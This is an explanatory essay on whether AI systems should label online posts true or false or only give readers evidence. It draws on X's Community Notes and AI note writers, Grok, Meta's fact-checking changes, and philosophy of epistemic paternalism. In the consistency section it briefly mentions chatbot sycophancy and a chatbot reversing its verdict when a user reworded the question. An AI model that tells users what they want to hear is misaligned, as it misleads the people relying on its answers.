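# Should AI judge whether online posts are true, or only help readers decide?

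## What an automated flag is and what it can say

Automated fact-checking uses software to find claims that may be false, compare them with evidence and report the result. Social platforms began using it in the late 2010s because people post far more than any staff of journalists could read. Readers usually see the result as a flag, which is anything a platform attaches to a post because the post may be false or misleading. Some flags give a verdict that a claim is true, false or somewhere on a scale between them. Others are reader aids, which give people something to judge the claim with, such as evidence, a question, a rating of the source or the origin of an image, and leave the verdict to them.

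Researchers, platforms and fact-checkers disagree about whether AI should state what is true and false or only help readers judge for themselves. A middle option is to have AI draft the flag and people decide whether to show it. X, formerly Twitter, already runs such a system.

### One post through five steps

A rumour about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election shows most of the difficulties. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how a right-wing influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating its California ballot counts. X users then shared the shifting numbers as evidence that somebody was rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate. Elon Musk, who owns X, amplified the allegation. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it.

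Suppose a platform runs its checking software on this post within the first hour. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest for builders of such software, lists the steps: find a claim worth checking, look for an earlier fact-check of it, gather evidence, verify the claim against the evidence, and explain the verdict. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can now do all of these steps.

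Much of any post can't be checked, such as the influencer's indignation, which is neither true nor false. The statement "the count was rigged" does have a true or false answer. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an LLM breaks a complex claim into smaller ones and checks each. The ballot post yields at least two. The first, that the AP's totals changed as the screenshot shows, is true. The second is the accusation that somebody tampered with the count. A single label on the post has to cover both the true claim and the accusation.

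Someone also has to choose which posts to check. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the first step as identifying claims worth checking, but X selects posts differently. Its Community Notes system lets users write notes to go under misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It now also admits AI note writers, automated accounts that submit notes for users to rate. The busiest of these belongs to X itself and ranks posts by how likely they are to end up with a note that raters find helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work for X. Posts reach the AI writers when users request a note or ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether something is true. The widest feed held about 24,400 posts a day in June 2026, and the ranking model let 17% of them through. So a false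 post never reaches the AI writers unless a user queries it, and the ranking model will probably remove any post on which no note could win agreement before the search for evidence begins.

Next the software compares the claim with existing fact-checks. Professional fact-checkers, meaning journalists or organisations that investigate claims and publish rated findings, often add a tag called ClaimReview to their pages so that machines can recognise them. Google (2017) explained that Google News looks for this tag when deciding which articles to mark as fact-checks. Finding a match takes little work, and a human has reached the verdict behind it. But in the first hour of the ballot rumour there was probably nothing to match. Fact-checkers wrote the story up quickly, but the software would still have had to wait for them. Meanwhile it would have found fact-checks of similar rumours. DiResta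 points out that the same election stories about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines return every cycle, with only the place changed. An old debunking of a rumour about another county's count would look very like the ballot post, but it would not show whether the claim about Los Angeles was true.

Without a match, the software must gather evidence. DiResta built an AI note writer for election rumours and found that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. An official may explain an incident on Facebook, where people can read the post but the bot may not be able to. The bot then cannot use the information until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it somewhere accessible. Better search tools would not remove all delay, because people who know about the event must first look into it and publish an answer, and they are busy on election day. The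 method also assumes that the documents it finds are factual, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* notes, so if they are wrong, the verdict will be too.

The verdict is what researchers call a prediction, meaning the model's estimate of which label fits the evidence. They train and test such models on claims that already have labels. One popular dataset, Liar, takes its claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, so a "correct" answer there is one that agrees with PolitiFact. Another, FEVER, pairs claims that people wrote for the dataset with evidence from Wikipedia. For the ballot post, the right label would have changed within the day. Before anyone had responded, a careful checker could have said at most "no evidence for this". Once the AP and the state had answered, "false" became defensible. A system limited to "true" and "false" would have had to guess in the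 first hour, when rumours do much of their spreading.

The last part is the justification, a short explanation that readers may see beside the label. Fluent, well-cited prose is evidence that a model can defend a label, but only weak evidence that the label is right. In the 2026 CheckThat! task, for example, entrants received a claim, the verdict that professional fact-checkers had already reached and a set of documents, and their software had to write an article. The DS@GT team sensibly gave the verdict to a small language model at the start, so that it would write towards that conclusion.

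X's own AI writer adds a self-criticism stage, in which several other models try to reject the draft. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, and if the draft claims that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture. Miller and colleagues report that the writer submitted notes on 12% to 30% of the posts for which it drafted one, depending on the feed. Human raters then assess the submitted notes, and X's bridging algorithm publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Both people and AI writers submitted notes on the Pratt rumour, but none met that condition, so none appeared.

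### What the reader may see

Suppose the software correctly concludes that the screenshot is genuine but no rigging took place. The platform still has to decide what to do with that conclusion. The options below run from most to least directive, with example wordings for the ballot post.

| Flag | What happens to the ballot post | Does it state a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The post disappears | Implicitly |
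| Reduced reach | The post stays up unmarked, and fewer people see it | Implicitly, and out of sight |
| "False" label | "False. Fact-checkers found no rigging." | Yes |
| "Missing context" label | "Missing context. Vote totals change during a count." | In part |
| Written note with sources | "The screenshot shows the AP updating its totals. The AP and state officials dispute the claim of rigging," with links | Usually, without the word |
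| Source rating | A reliability score beside the account or website | No |
| Image-origin label | "Screenshot of the AP results page," with a date | No |
| Question or prompt | "Have you thought about whether this is accurate?" | No |
| Answer on request | Nothing, until a reader asks a chatbot | Often, to the person who asked |

Meta now removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to *Community Notes PAO*, the company's running reply to its Oversight Board. A complaint about a count already under way would not obviously qualify. Reducing a post's reach is gentler, but it can happen without the author or readers ever learning of it, in which case they can't dispute it.

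Some of the milder flags would do little for the ballot post and might do harm. A source rating works when a dubious website makes a dubious claim, but this post shows a page from the Associated Press, and a high score for the AP would make the rumour seem more credible than it is. An image-origin label has the same problem, because it would correctly confirm that the screenshot is real, and the accusation relies on the screenshot being real. Origin labels are more useful for posts such as an old photograph with a new caption or a picture from an image generator.

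A prompt has a clear advantage over everything above it in the table, because whoever shows it needs no knowledge of Los Angeles and can't be wrong about it. But the prompt also teaches the reader nothing about Los Angeles. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes "content-neutral" measures of this kind, including advertisements on Facebook and Twitter that encouraged people to consider accuracy before sharing.

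The bottom row doesn't quite fit its position. Only people who ask for an answer receive one, but that answer may be as blunt as any "false" label. "Directive" covers both whether a flag states a verdict and whether people receive it without asking, and a platform can choose one without the other.

Written notes blur the line between verdict and reader aid more than any other flag, which matters because platforms have been moving toward notes. Meta describes its notes as added context. X screens drafts from new AI writers with a model that scores whether a note addresses the post's claims without imparting opinion, so the notes that pass tend to sound neutral. But X also requires every AI writer to give what amounts to a verdict. The writer must supply a text of up to 280 characters with a link to a source, and classify the post as "misinformed or potentially misleading" or as "not misleading".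 If it chooses the first, it must add a reason from a list that includes missing context, outdated information and satire out of context.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, examines how AI writers used these boxes over the seven months to March 2026. The AI writers classified the post as misleading in all of their 31,464 notes, compared with 82.4% of notes by human writers. They ticked "missing important context" on 80.3% of notes and "factual error" on 67.9%, which means that many posts got both. R Street attributes the 100% rate to the interface, which by its account gives AI writers no way to mark a post as not misleading, though X's documentation does list that option. The cause may be as much how people build the writers, since X's own AI writer writes nothing when it finds a post not misleading. Either way, when an AI note appears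 under the ballot post, an AI has already classified the post as misleading, and most readers will understand that without seeing the form.

Not every note gives a verdict, and some only explain a joke or date a photograph. Mantzarlis (2026) observed in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the notes on Meta's platforms during the American midterms of November 2026 were not always fact-checks. Whether a note is a verdict or a reader aid depends on its wording.

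### Mistakes by the software and mistakes by the reader

A false positive is a true or acceptable post flagged as false. For example, if a county clerk reposted the AP screenshot to explain why totals change during a count, image-matching software would find a copy of the rumour and might label the clerk's explanation "false".

A false negative is a false post with no flag. These can be very common. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterms. A false negative isn't always the AI model's mistake. In the Pratt case, AI writers drafted corrections, but the rating process held them back. Readers can't tell this apart from a model missing a false post, because they see no flag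 in either case.

Discernment is how much more a person believes, or is willing to share, true items than false ones. A reader who believes 70 of every 100 true posts and 40 of every 100 false ones has a gap of 30 points. A stern campaign about fake news might lower those figures to 50 and 20. The reader would then believe half as many false posts, but the gap would still be 30 points, because the campaign
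made the reader more suspicious of everything and no better at telling true from false. So a fall in belief in false posts alone is a poor measure of whether a flag works.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when the answer is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about the ballot post and accepts a correct reply without checking it has not over-relied. An experiment that measures over-reliance therefore has to include wrong answers.

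Measurements of how often AI misjudges posts go out of date faster than findings about how readers react to its mistakes. False positive and false negative rates are specific to a model, so a figure from 2023 may be of little use for judging a model from late 2026. Reactions to a wrong label depend mostly on people, who change more slowly, so an old experiment can still be informative about them.

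### From "disputed" to Community Notes

Facebook introduced the first widely known flags in December 2016, after that year's American presidential election. Fact-checking organisations reviewed suspect stories, and Facebook added a "disputed" mark to the ones they rejected. A year later the company replaced the mark with links to related articles, partly because it thought a red flag could entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct. Facebook had therefore moved from giving verdicts to helping readers decide years before LLMs could do the work.

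Platforms used automation to support human fact-checkers. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Facebook and Twitter used algorithms to pick out potentially false articles and paid outside fact-checkers to verify them, as the marketing researcher Cameron Martel explains in Glauser's article. Facebook also used matching software to apply one human verdict to every copy of the same claim. It reported that in April 2020 it put warnings on about 50 million posts about COVID-19, based on roughly 7,500 fact-check articles. That is more than 6,000 posts per article, so the fact-checkers could have looked at only a small fraction of the posts. Twitter's pandemic labels were often softer, with a link inviting readers to "get the facts."

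In January 2021, Twitter opened a small pilot called Birdwatch, in which volunteers wrote the corrections. In November 2022, under its new owner, the company renamed it Community Notes and began to show the best-rated notes under posts.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed on 7 January 2025, when it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and move to notes of its own, according to its later request for advice (Meta, 2025). It began testing on 18 March with an algorithm from X and some 200,000 potential contributors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta plans to test community notes using an algorithm from X*, and predicted that notes would be less biased than the fact-checkers and eventually operate at a larger scale. The old programme ended that April. In a post quoted in El Venezolano Houston's *El programa de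 verificación de Meta dejará de funcionar en EEUU*, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, promised that the notes would come without penalties. Under the old programme Meta also cut the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, so the change removed two flags, the label and the reduced reach.

AI arrived on X by two routes. Grok began answering users' questions under posts in early March 2025, and "@grok is this true?" became a common reply. Then X invited outside developers to build AI note writers. Product Hunt's *AI Note Writer API* (2025), a listing of new software, dates the launch to 2 July 2025, and Miller and colleagues say the first writer was admitted on 2 September. By June 2026 X's own writer accounted for 52% of the notes on public display. X began to combine the two routes in February 2026, when it started testing "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts at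 a contributor's request and other contributors then refine, as Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes.

Meta wants to expand Community Notes abroad and asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board advised keeping notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, countries with a history of organised disinformation networks, and repressive states until Meta could show that it can protect contributors. It also expressed "serious doubts" that notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because few appear, they appear late, and they depend on reliable information from elsewhere. The Board based these doubts on research about similar schemes, and Meta had given it only some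 high-level figures, in confidence. Meta had not asked whether fact-checking should continue, so the Board made no recommendation on that.

On 9 September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, including Mexico and Argentina. Meta hopes that notes will become the standard way of adding context and end the need for its fact-checking programme there, but it has given no timeline, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). During the test, the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checkers continue their work, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026).

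The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) addressed the question of replacement this time, urging Meta the next day not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta had told the Board that the two programmes serve distinct purposes. If so, they argued, the success of notes is no reason to close fact-checking, and closing it could weaken both, since notes often cite the fact-checkers' work. There is some evidence that the purposes do differ in practice. Meta's notes outnumber the old fact-checks, yet *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found them on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The co-chairs also asked for a review of the American programme, with data open to researchers, before any expansion, and for an analysis of the risks in each country. They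 were still waiting for Meta's first report on how it would choose.

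## The case for letting AI issue verdicts

Meta and X both let people decide which notes appear. A bolder proposal is to show readers an AI's verdict directly. Some supporters want the verdict under the post, where everyone sees it, while others are content with a chatbot that answers people who ask.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, gives LLMs "one cheer" because people can use them to settle disputes about facts. *Are you there Grok?*, an essay in the American magazine The Argument, suggests that a handful of chatbots may be restoring a shared reality. Both essays discuss answers that people request from AI, and neither argues that platforms should label posts. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a browser extension, built by a researcher named Sallami, that has an LLM search the web before it answers.

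There is less support for showing verdicts to everyone. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, tested labels under simulated posts and concluded that Republicans now treat AI as a credible source. But the experiment measured reactions to labels, and Hegemann leaves open how good an AI's own labels would be. A reader commenting on the blog Noahpinion goes further, calling for the European Union to force platforms to run automated checks. Keith Coleman, who runs product at X, is quoted in Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* as saying that people "clearly value" AI-written notes. Human raters approved those notes, so his remark supports letting AI draft notes more than letting it issue verdicts.

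Even people who build AI systems to verify claims often don't argue for letting them issue verdicts. *TRUST Agents* (2026), for example, uses several AI models together to verify claims but isn't meant to replace human judgment. The best case for direct verdicts therefore has to draw on people who accept some of its premises but reject its conclusion.

### Volume and speed

A false post does much of its damage early, and human checkers can't reach most posts in time. If both claims are true, a platform that waits for human checkers gives most readers no help in judging whether a post is true.

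*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) gives good evidence that fact-checks miss many rumours and come late. A Google search for fact-checks of 135 rumours about the 2022 American midterms, which researchers had logged as they appeared on Twitter, found one for only 63 of them, or 47%. The median fact-check came four days after the rumour began, and on average 79% of a rumour's posts had already been shared when its fact-check came out. Popularity made little difference, since fact-checkers covered only 14 of the 26 rumours that spread fastest on their first day. The search counted only articles that call themselves fact-checks, so ordinary news reports may have corrected some of the other rumours.

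AI is much faster than Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) followed 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts received a visible Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

A fast wrong answer can still be worse than none. In October 2025 somebody proposed a Community Note saying that a video of a huge protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong and X never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a since-deleted post, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). A platform that published every draft immediately would have shown that mistake under the video to everyone. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against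 trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, though it accepts that Grok's answers may be right more often than wrong at scale.

The speed argument depends on how often the AI's verdicts are right in the first hour, before any reporter has published on the claim. A good test would give the system the same posts again a day later and compare the answers.

### Competence

The argument from competence has two premises, that readers should get their verdict from whoever checks best and that on many claims the best checker is now an AI. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) comes close to asserting the second. Mike Caulfield devised SIFT, a widely taught routine for checking claims online, and has built automated fact-checkers for eight years. In November 2026 he tested a new fact-checking agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, on 82 photographs that were circulating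 on X. Some were authentic, some were fake, and some were real but wrongly described. He had tuned the agent on a couple of hundred other items, and it ran overnight without supervision.

One of the 82 posts showed a picture, supposedly of Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004, next to a picture of the pair recreating the trip in 2026. The check went roughly as follows.

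1. The agent traced the two pictures to an earlier post of 19 November, where they had already appeared together.
2. It found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. They would then have met around 2009, five years after the supposed shopping trip.
3. It examined the shop display. The children hold PlayStation 2 copies, but green Xbox copies of the same game stand behind the boy.
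4. It found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops on 7 June 2005, so no shop there should have stocked it in 2004.
5. It noted distorted lettering on the cases, which suggests AI generation, and concluded that the scene was fabricated and its maker unknown.

The picture also carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some image generators add. The agent couldn't read the watermark and reached its conclusion from other clues, so the watermark independently confirms that conclusion. Caulfield thinks even an experienced fact-checker would have struggled to find the Xbox date.

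That is impressive, but Caulfield both built the agent and graded it. He reports no error count and no comparison with professionals working on the same photographs. Many of the checks also relied on older debunkings, though he fairly points out that most human fact-checking does the same. He writes that the agent's output "requires human validation", and he doesn't conclude that it should publish its own verdicts. He expects fact-checking to thrive as a profession, and forecasts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely AI-driven process that works through claims in batches.

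Readers usually get whatever their platform or search engine provides, not Caulfield's agent, and the quality varies. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated false claims when asked about them, even after it had published corrections. But that same month Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. An automated site called Factually denied that a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor with a pepper ball, although the shooting had been widely reported. The site cited many sources in its articles and said that they relied on the materials supplied. The blogger aphyr, in *The Future of Fact-Checking is Lies, I Guess*, calls that caveat splitting hairs,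 because choosing the sources is part of checking.

Caulfield responded to such cases in 2025, arguing in his newsletter *The End(s) of Argument* that many apparent errors come from investigations that somebody stopped too soon. That may well be right, but it weakens any argument that combines his results with Grok's speed. If the agent took eight hours over the 82 photographs, it averaged about six minutes each, compared with Grok's one. That would still be much faster than a human fact-checker. The figure that matters is the error rate of the system a platform would run, at the speed the platform would run it, measured on posts and by graders that the system's builder didn't choose.

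### Demand

One argument for letting AI issue verdicts is that people already ask for them and should get a direct answer. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Some people who send it are joking or mocking the poster, but many want to know. Wack and Warren had an LLM sort the queries in their sample, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question.

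Wack and Warren also found that, among the questioned posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. This strengthens the argument, because people often doubt accurate posts, and a system that flags only falsehoods cannot confirm that those posts are accurate. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample, but X's rules kept all of them from public display. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish "true" verdicts either. Across 39 organisations, these made up about 8% of verdicts. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is an exception at 73.7%. The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's accuracy, but a second AI model agreed with most of a sample of its verdicts.

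Demand for verdicts supports giving them on request much better than showing them to everyone, because the thousands of others who scroll past a post haven't agreed to receive one. In practice, though, a verdict given to one person can also reach people who didn't ask. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, but they are public replies, and Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* points out that users can like and repost them into other people's feeds.

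Meeting the demand for verdicts may also leave other readers with fewer Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how busy Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after the chatbot arrived, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. A projection from three months of earlier data can't rule out other causes. But if Grok did draw people away, readers who never ask it anything lost notes they would otherwise have seen. The argument from demand extends to those readers only if they want verdicts too. A platform could find out by, for example, offering them a setting and counting how many switch it on.

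### Candour

If the software has good grounds to rate a claim false and most readers won't study the evidence, a platform that shows the evidence but withholds the conclusion may mislead them. In the case of the rumour about the Los Angeles count, a note that the AP and state officials "dispute the claim of rigging" is accurate. But a person who glances at it for two seconds may still think the question is open, whereas the label "false" would have given them the software's conclusion that no rigging took place.

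Some evidence suggests that readers do hurry. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study from March 2025, in which people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above their search results. But this finding also supports the case against verdicts, because if people stop looking when an answer is already there, verdicts may partly cause the inattention that is supposed to justify them.

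Being candid also means admitting doubt. Another of Caulfield's 82 posts paired a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened with the claim that the brace caused his death. After Caulfield added a watermark check by hand, the result was that AI had made or edited the picture, Kennedy did wear a brace, and its role in his death is disputed. Calling the post "true" or "false" would not have been candid, but a hurried reader may skip the paragraph needed to explain all this. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample even named a source or gave a link.

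The case for AI verdicts is strongest for simple claims where the evidence strongly favors one side. Even then, it assumes that readers judge better with the verdict than without it. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same evidence but only one of them the verdict. The assumption can't be taken for granted, because DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that verdicts from an older model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

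### Consistency

The argument from consistency is that fair treatment means holding every speaker to the same standard, which a single system can do and dozens of newsrooms can't. In 2022, fact-checkers covered 52% of the right-leaning election rumours that Wack and colleagues studied and 21% of the left-leaning ones. The gap shrank once the researchers accounted for the kind of claim each rumour made, and they don't think it shows bias against the right, but a suspicious reader who sees only the totals will think it does.

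Matthews gives the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot and killed in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok, which Musk's own company built, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, in a thread full of conservatives who didn't want that answer. Matthews expects other companies' models to answer much the same way, because until users add context of their own, they behave "basically the same way for everyone". He has some doubt because of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is using them.

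A chatbot's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute over education statistics in which Perplexity, another chatbot, first endorsed a post and then changed its response when a user changed the question. Grok and Perplexity also gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, according to Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). A platform that showed verdicts to everyone could reduce these problems by using one model and one fixed question. It could also choose the posts itself. When users choose, both Democrats and Republicans ask more often about posts by Republicans. Consistency is therefore a reason to show verdicts to everyone, even though the argument from demand favours verdicts on request.

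But a single system would also repeat its mistakes consistently, and its owner could change every verdict at once. The Argument concedes that a shared reality needn't be a true one. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper, suggests that a complex web of human intermediaries who contest one another's claims may regulate information better than a centralised AI. Researchers could easily test whether AI is even consistent by giving a model the same claim under the names of different politicians and in several wordings, and counting how often the verdict changes.

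## The case for helping readers judge for themselves

Supporters of reader aids want software to find the evidence and let the reader draw the conclusion. They can hold this view while accepting that an AI like Caulfield's agent finds details most people would miss, such as the release date of an Xbox game.

*The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) says that in good professional fact-checking, most of the effort already goes into finding and explaining evidence rather than into the final rating. Yet researchers have mostly built software that produces ratings. Schlichtkrull and colleagues read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking to find out who was supposed to use the results, and how. Although 82 of the papers aimed to limit misinformation, 56% described the intended use too vaguely to assess.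 Some 22% proposed automating the whole process, 18% proposed helping journalists write fact-checks, and only 8% proposed helping people judge what they read.

Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel originally proposed automated fact-checking in 2014 as a tool for ordinary citizens. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) used an LLM-based system to classify newer papers in the same way. They found fewer proposals for full automation and more work on written justifications, but these were meant to assist human fact-checkers. Researchers have therefore moved away from machine verdicts, but not much towards tools for readers.

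### Respect for the reader's judgment

The moral argument for reader aids, in its simplest form, is that adults are entitled to work out for themselves what to believe. A platform that attaches an unrequested verdict for the reader's own good interferes with that right. On this view, a platform that wants to help should supply evidence and let the reader judge.

Philosophers call this sort of interference epistemic paternalism, which roughly means improving what people believe without asking whether they want the help. Alvin Goldman introduced the topic in a 1991 paper defending the practice. His main example was the American courtroom, where judges may keep evidence from jurors if it is likely to mislead them. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. If judges may withhold evidence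 when somebody's liberty is at stake, a critic of labels has to explain why a platform may not put a warning on a post. The critic could answer that the courtroom rules mainly protect the defendant, as Pritchard notes, not the jurors. But false posts about elections or vaccines also affect people who never read them.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people are prone to bias and also overestimate how well they reason, so they can see why others need a reasoning aid but not why they do. He concludes that interference without consent is sometimes justified. If he is right about overconfidence, the readers who most need an optional "see the evidence" button are the least likely to press it.

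Opponents of having AI judge posts ask what the interference is meant to achieve. Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that a paternalist must say whether better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives or because they are valuable in themselves. Improving people's lives is a good reason to judge a post about a dangerous remedy, but a weak reason to judge the fabricated picture of Bieber and Gomez buying a video game, which probably harmed nobody who believed it.

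Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that the effect of evidence depends on what else a person knows, so correcting one belief can distort another. For example, someone who sees "false" on the Los Angeles ballot screenshot might wrongly conclude that the AP's totals never changed. Knowing that totals change during a count would help this reader judge the next rumour. A platform that labels posts for millions of people can't know what each of them already believes.

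It isn't clear, though, that a label interferes with anyone. *Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel, 2020) quotes Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of epistemic paternalism, which requires interference with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit. Removing a post meets that condition, but labeling a post that everyone can still read hardly does. Castro and colleagues prefer a wider definition, which requires only acting to make people better informed, regardless of their wishes. Under that definition a label counts as paternalism, but so does an accuracy prompt or a box of sources that nobody requested. Neither definition separates verdicts from reader aids, so the simple version of the argument fails.

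Pritchard, who is broadly sympathetic to Goldman, offers a better basis for reader aids. If a parent tells a child that faulty wiring burned the house down, the child knows the cause, but doesn't understand the fire without some idea of how wiring can start one. Pritchard thinks understanding has a value that true belief alone lacks, and that parents should guide a child to a good source when they can, instead of supplying the answer. Similarly, a reader who learns why vote totals shift gains more than one who only sees the label "false". But a platform can put an explanation next to a verdict, and some disputes offer little to understand. If the dispute is over whether a protest video is from 2017 or 2025, most readers only need the date.

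### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

The most developed design for an AI that withholds its verdict comes from research on medical and other expert decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what they think is the right answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

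Most AI advisers recommend an answer and may explain it, but the explanation supports only that answer, so a person who disagrees gets little further help. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each plausible answer and need not recommend any. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to help people find that evidence.

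Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion. The software starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three as likely. The doctor picks one, say basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other conditions and make the diagnosis.

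The same method would work on a disputed health claim. Suppose a post says that a herbal syrup stops people catching colds, and the software finds three trials, all invented for this example. In the first, 800 office workers caught as many colds on the syrup as on a dummy. In the second, which the maker paid for, 60 marathon runners caught half as many. In the third, the syrup made colds a day shorter. A plain verdict might read: "False. Studies show that this syrup does not prevent colds." An evaluative display would look more like this:

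| Possible answer | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents colds in most people | Runners had half as many colds | The much larger office trial found no difference |
| It prevents colds only in people under heavy physical strain | Runners had half as many colds | There were only 60 runners, and the maker paid |
| It shortens colds but doesn't prevent them | Colds ended a day sooner; office workers had no fewer | Runners had fewer colds |
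| It does nothing | Office workers had no fewer colds | Colds ended a day sooner |

The verdict is defensible and takes two seconds to read. But it leaves out the syrup's possible effect on the length of a cold, and someone who recovered quickly after taking it may decide that the label is wrong about everything. From the table, that person could learn that the syrup may have shortened their cold, and why this doesn't show that it prevents colds. A serious weakness of the table is that it gives each answer the same space, so a hurried reader may think the evidence is evenly balanced when the best trial supports one of them.

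Numbers could correct that impression. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version of evaluative AI on "weight of evidence", usually defined as the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Positive weights support the claim and negative ones count against it. Suppose the office result had a 5% chance of appearing if the syrup protected most people and a 60% chance if it didn't. The ratio would be 1/12 and the weight about −2.5. If the runners' result was twice as likely under the claim, its weight would be about +0.7. If the trials are independent, the weights add up to −1.8, which cuts the odds of the claim to a sixth of their earlier value. Displaying that total would in effect give readers a numerical verdict. Software can estimate the percentages from past cases in a medical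 dataset, but for most claims on social media they would be guesses.

Le and colleagues report that people made more accurate decisions with their approach than with recommendations, but that slightly more people made too little use of the AI. The benefit probably would not carry over to a social media feed. Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore, and he allows that plain recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise presents evaluative AI as a better fit for experts in fields such as medicine and law, because it takes more mental effort. A parent who asks a chatbot whether to give the syrup to a child is much closer to Miller's decision maker than somebody scrolling past the syrup post, so the design suits answers on request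 better than flags shown to everyone.

### One mistake, shown to everyone

Suppose a platform shows a million people the verdicts of a single system that is wrong about five claims in every 100. They all get the same wrong answer on those five claims. If they relied instead on many separate checkers, each wrong equally often but about different claims, the total number of wrong answers would stay the same. But on a typical claim, about 19 readers in 20 would get the right answer and could argue with those who didn't. Supporters of reader aids fear losing that disagreement, because it is often how people discover mistakes.

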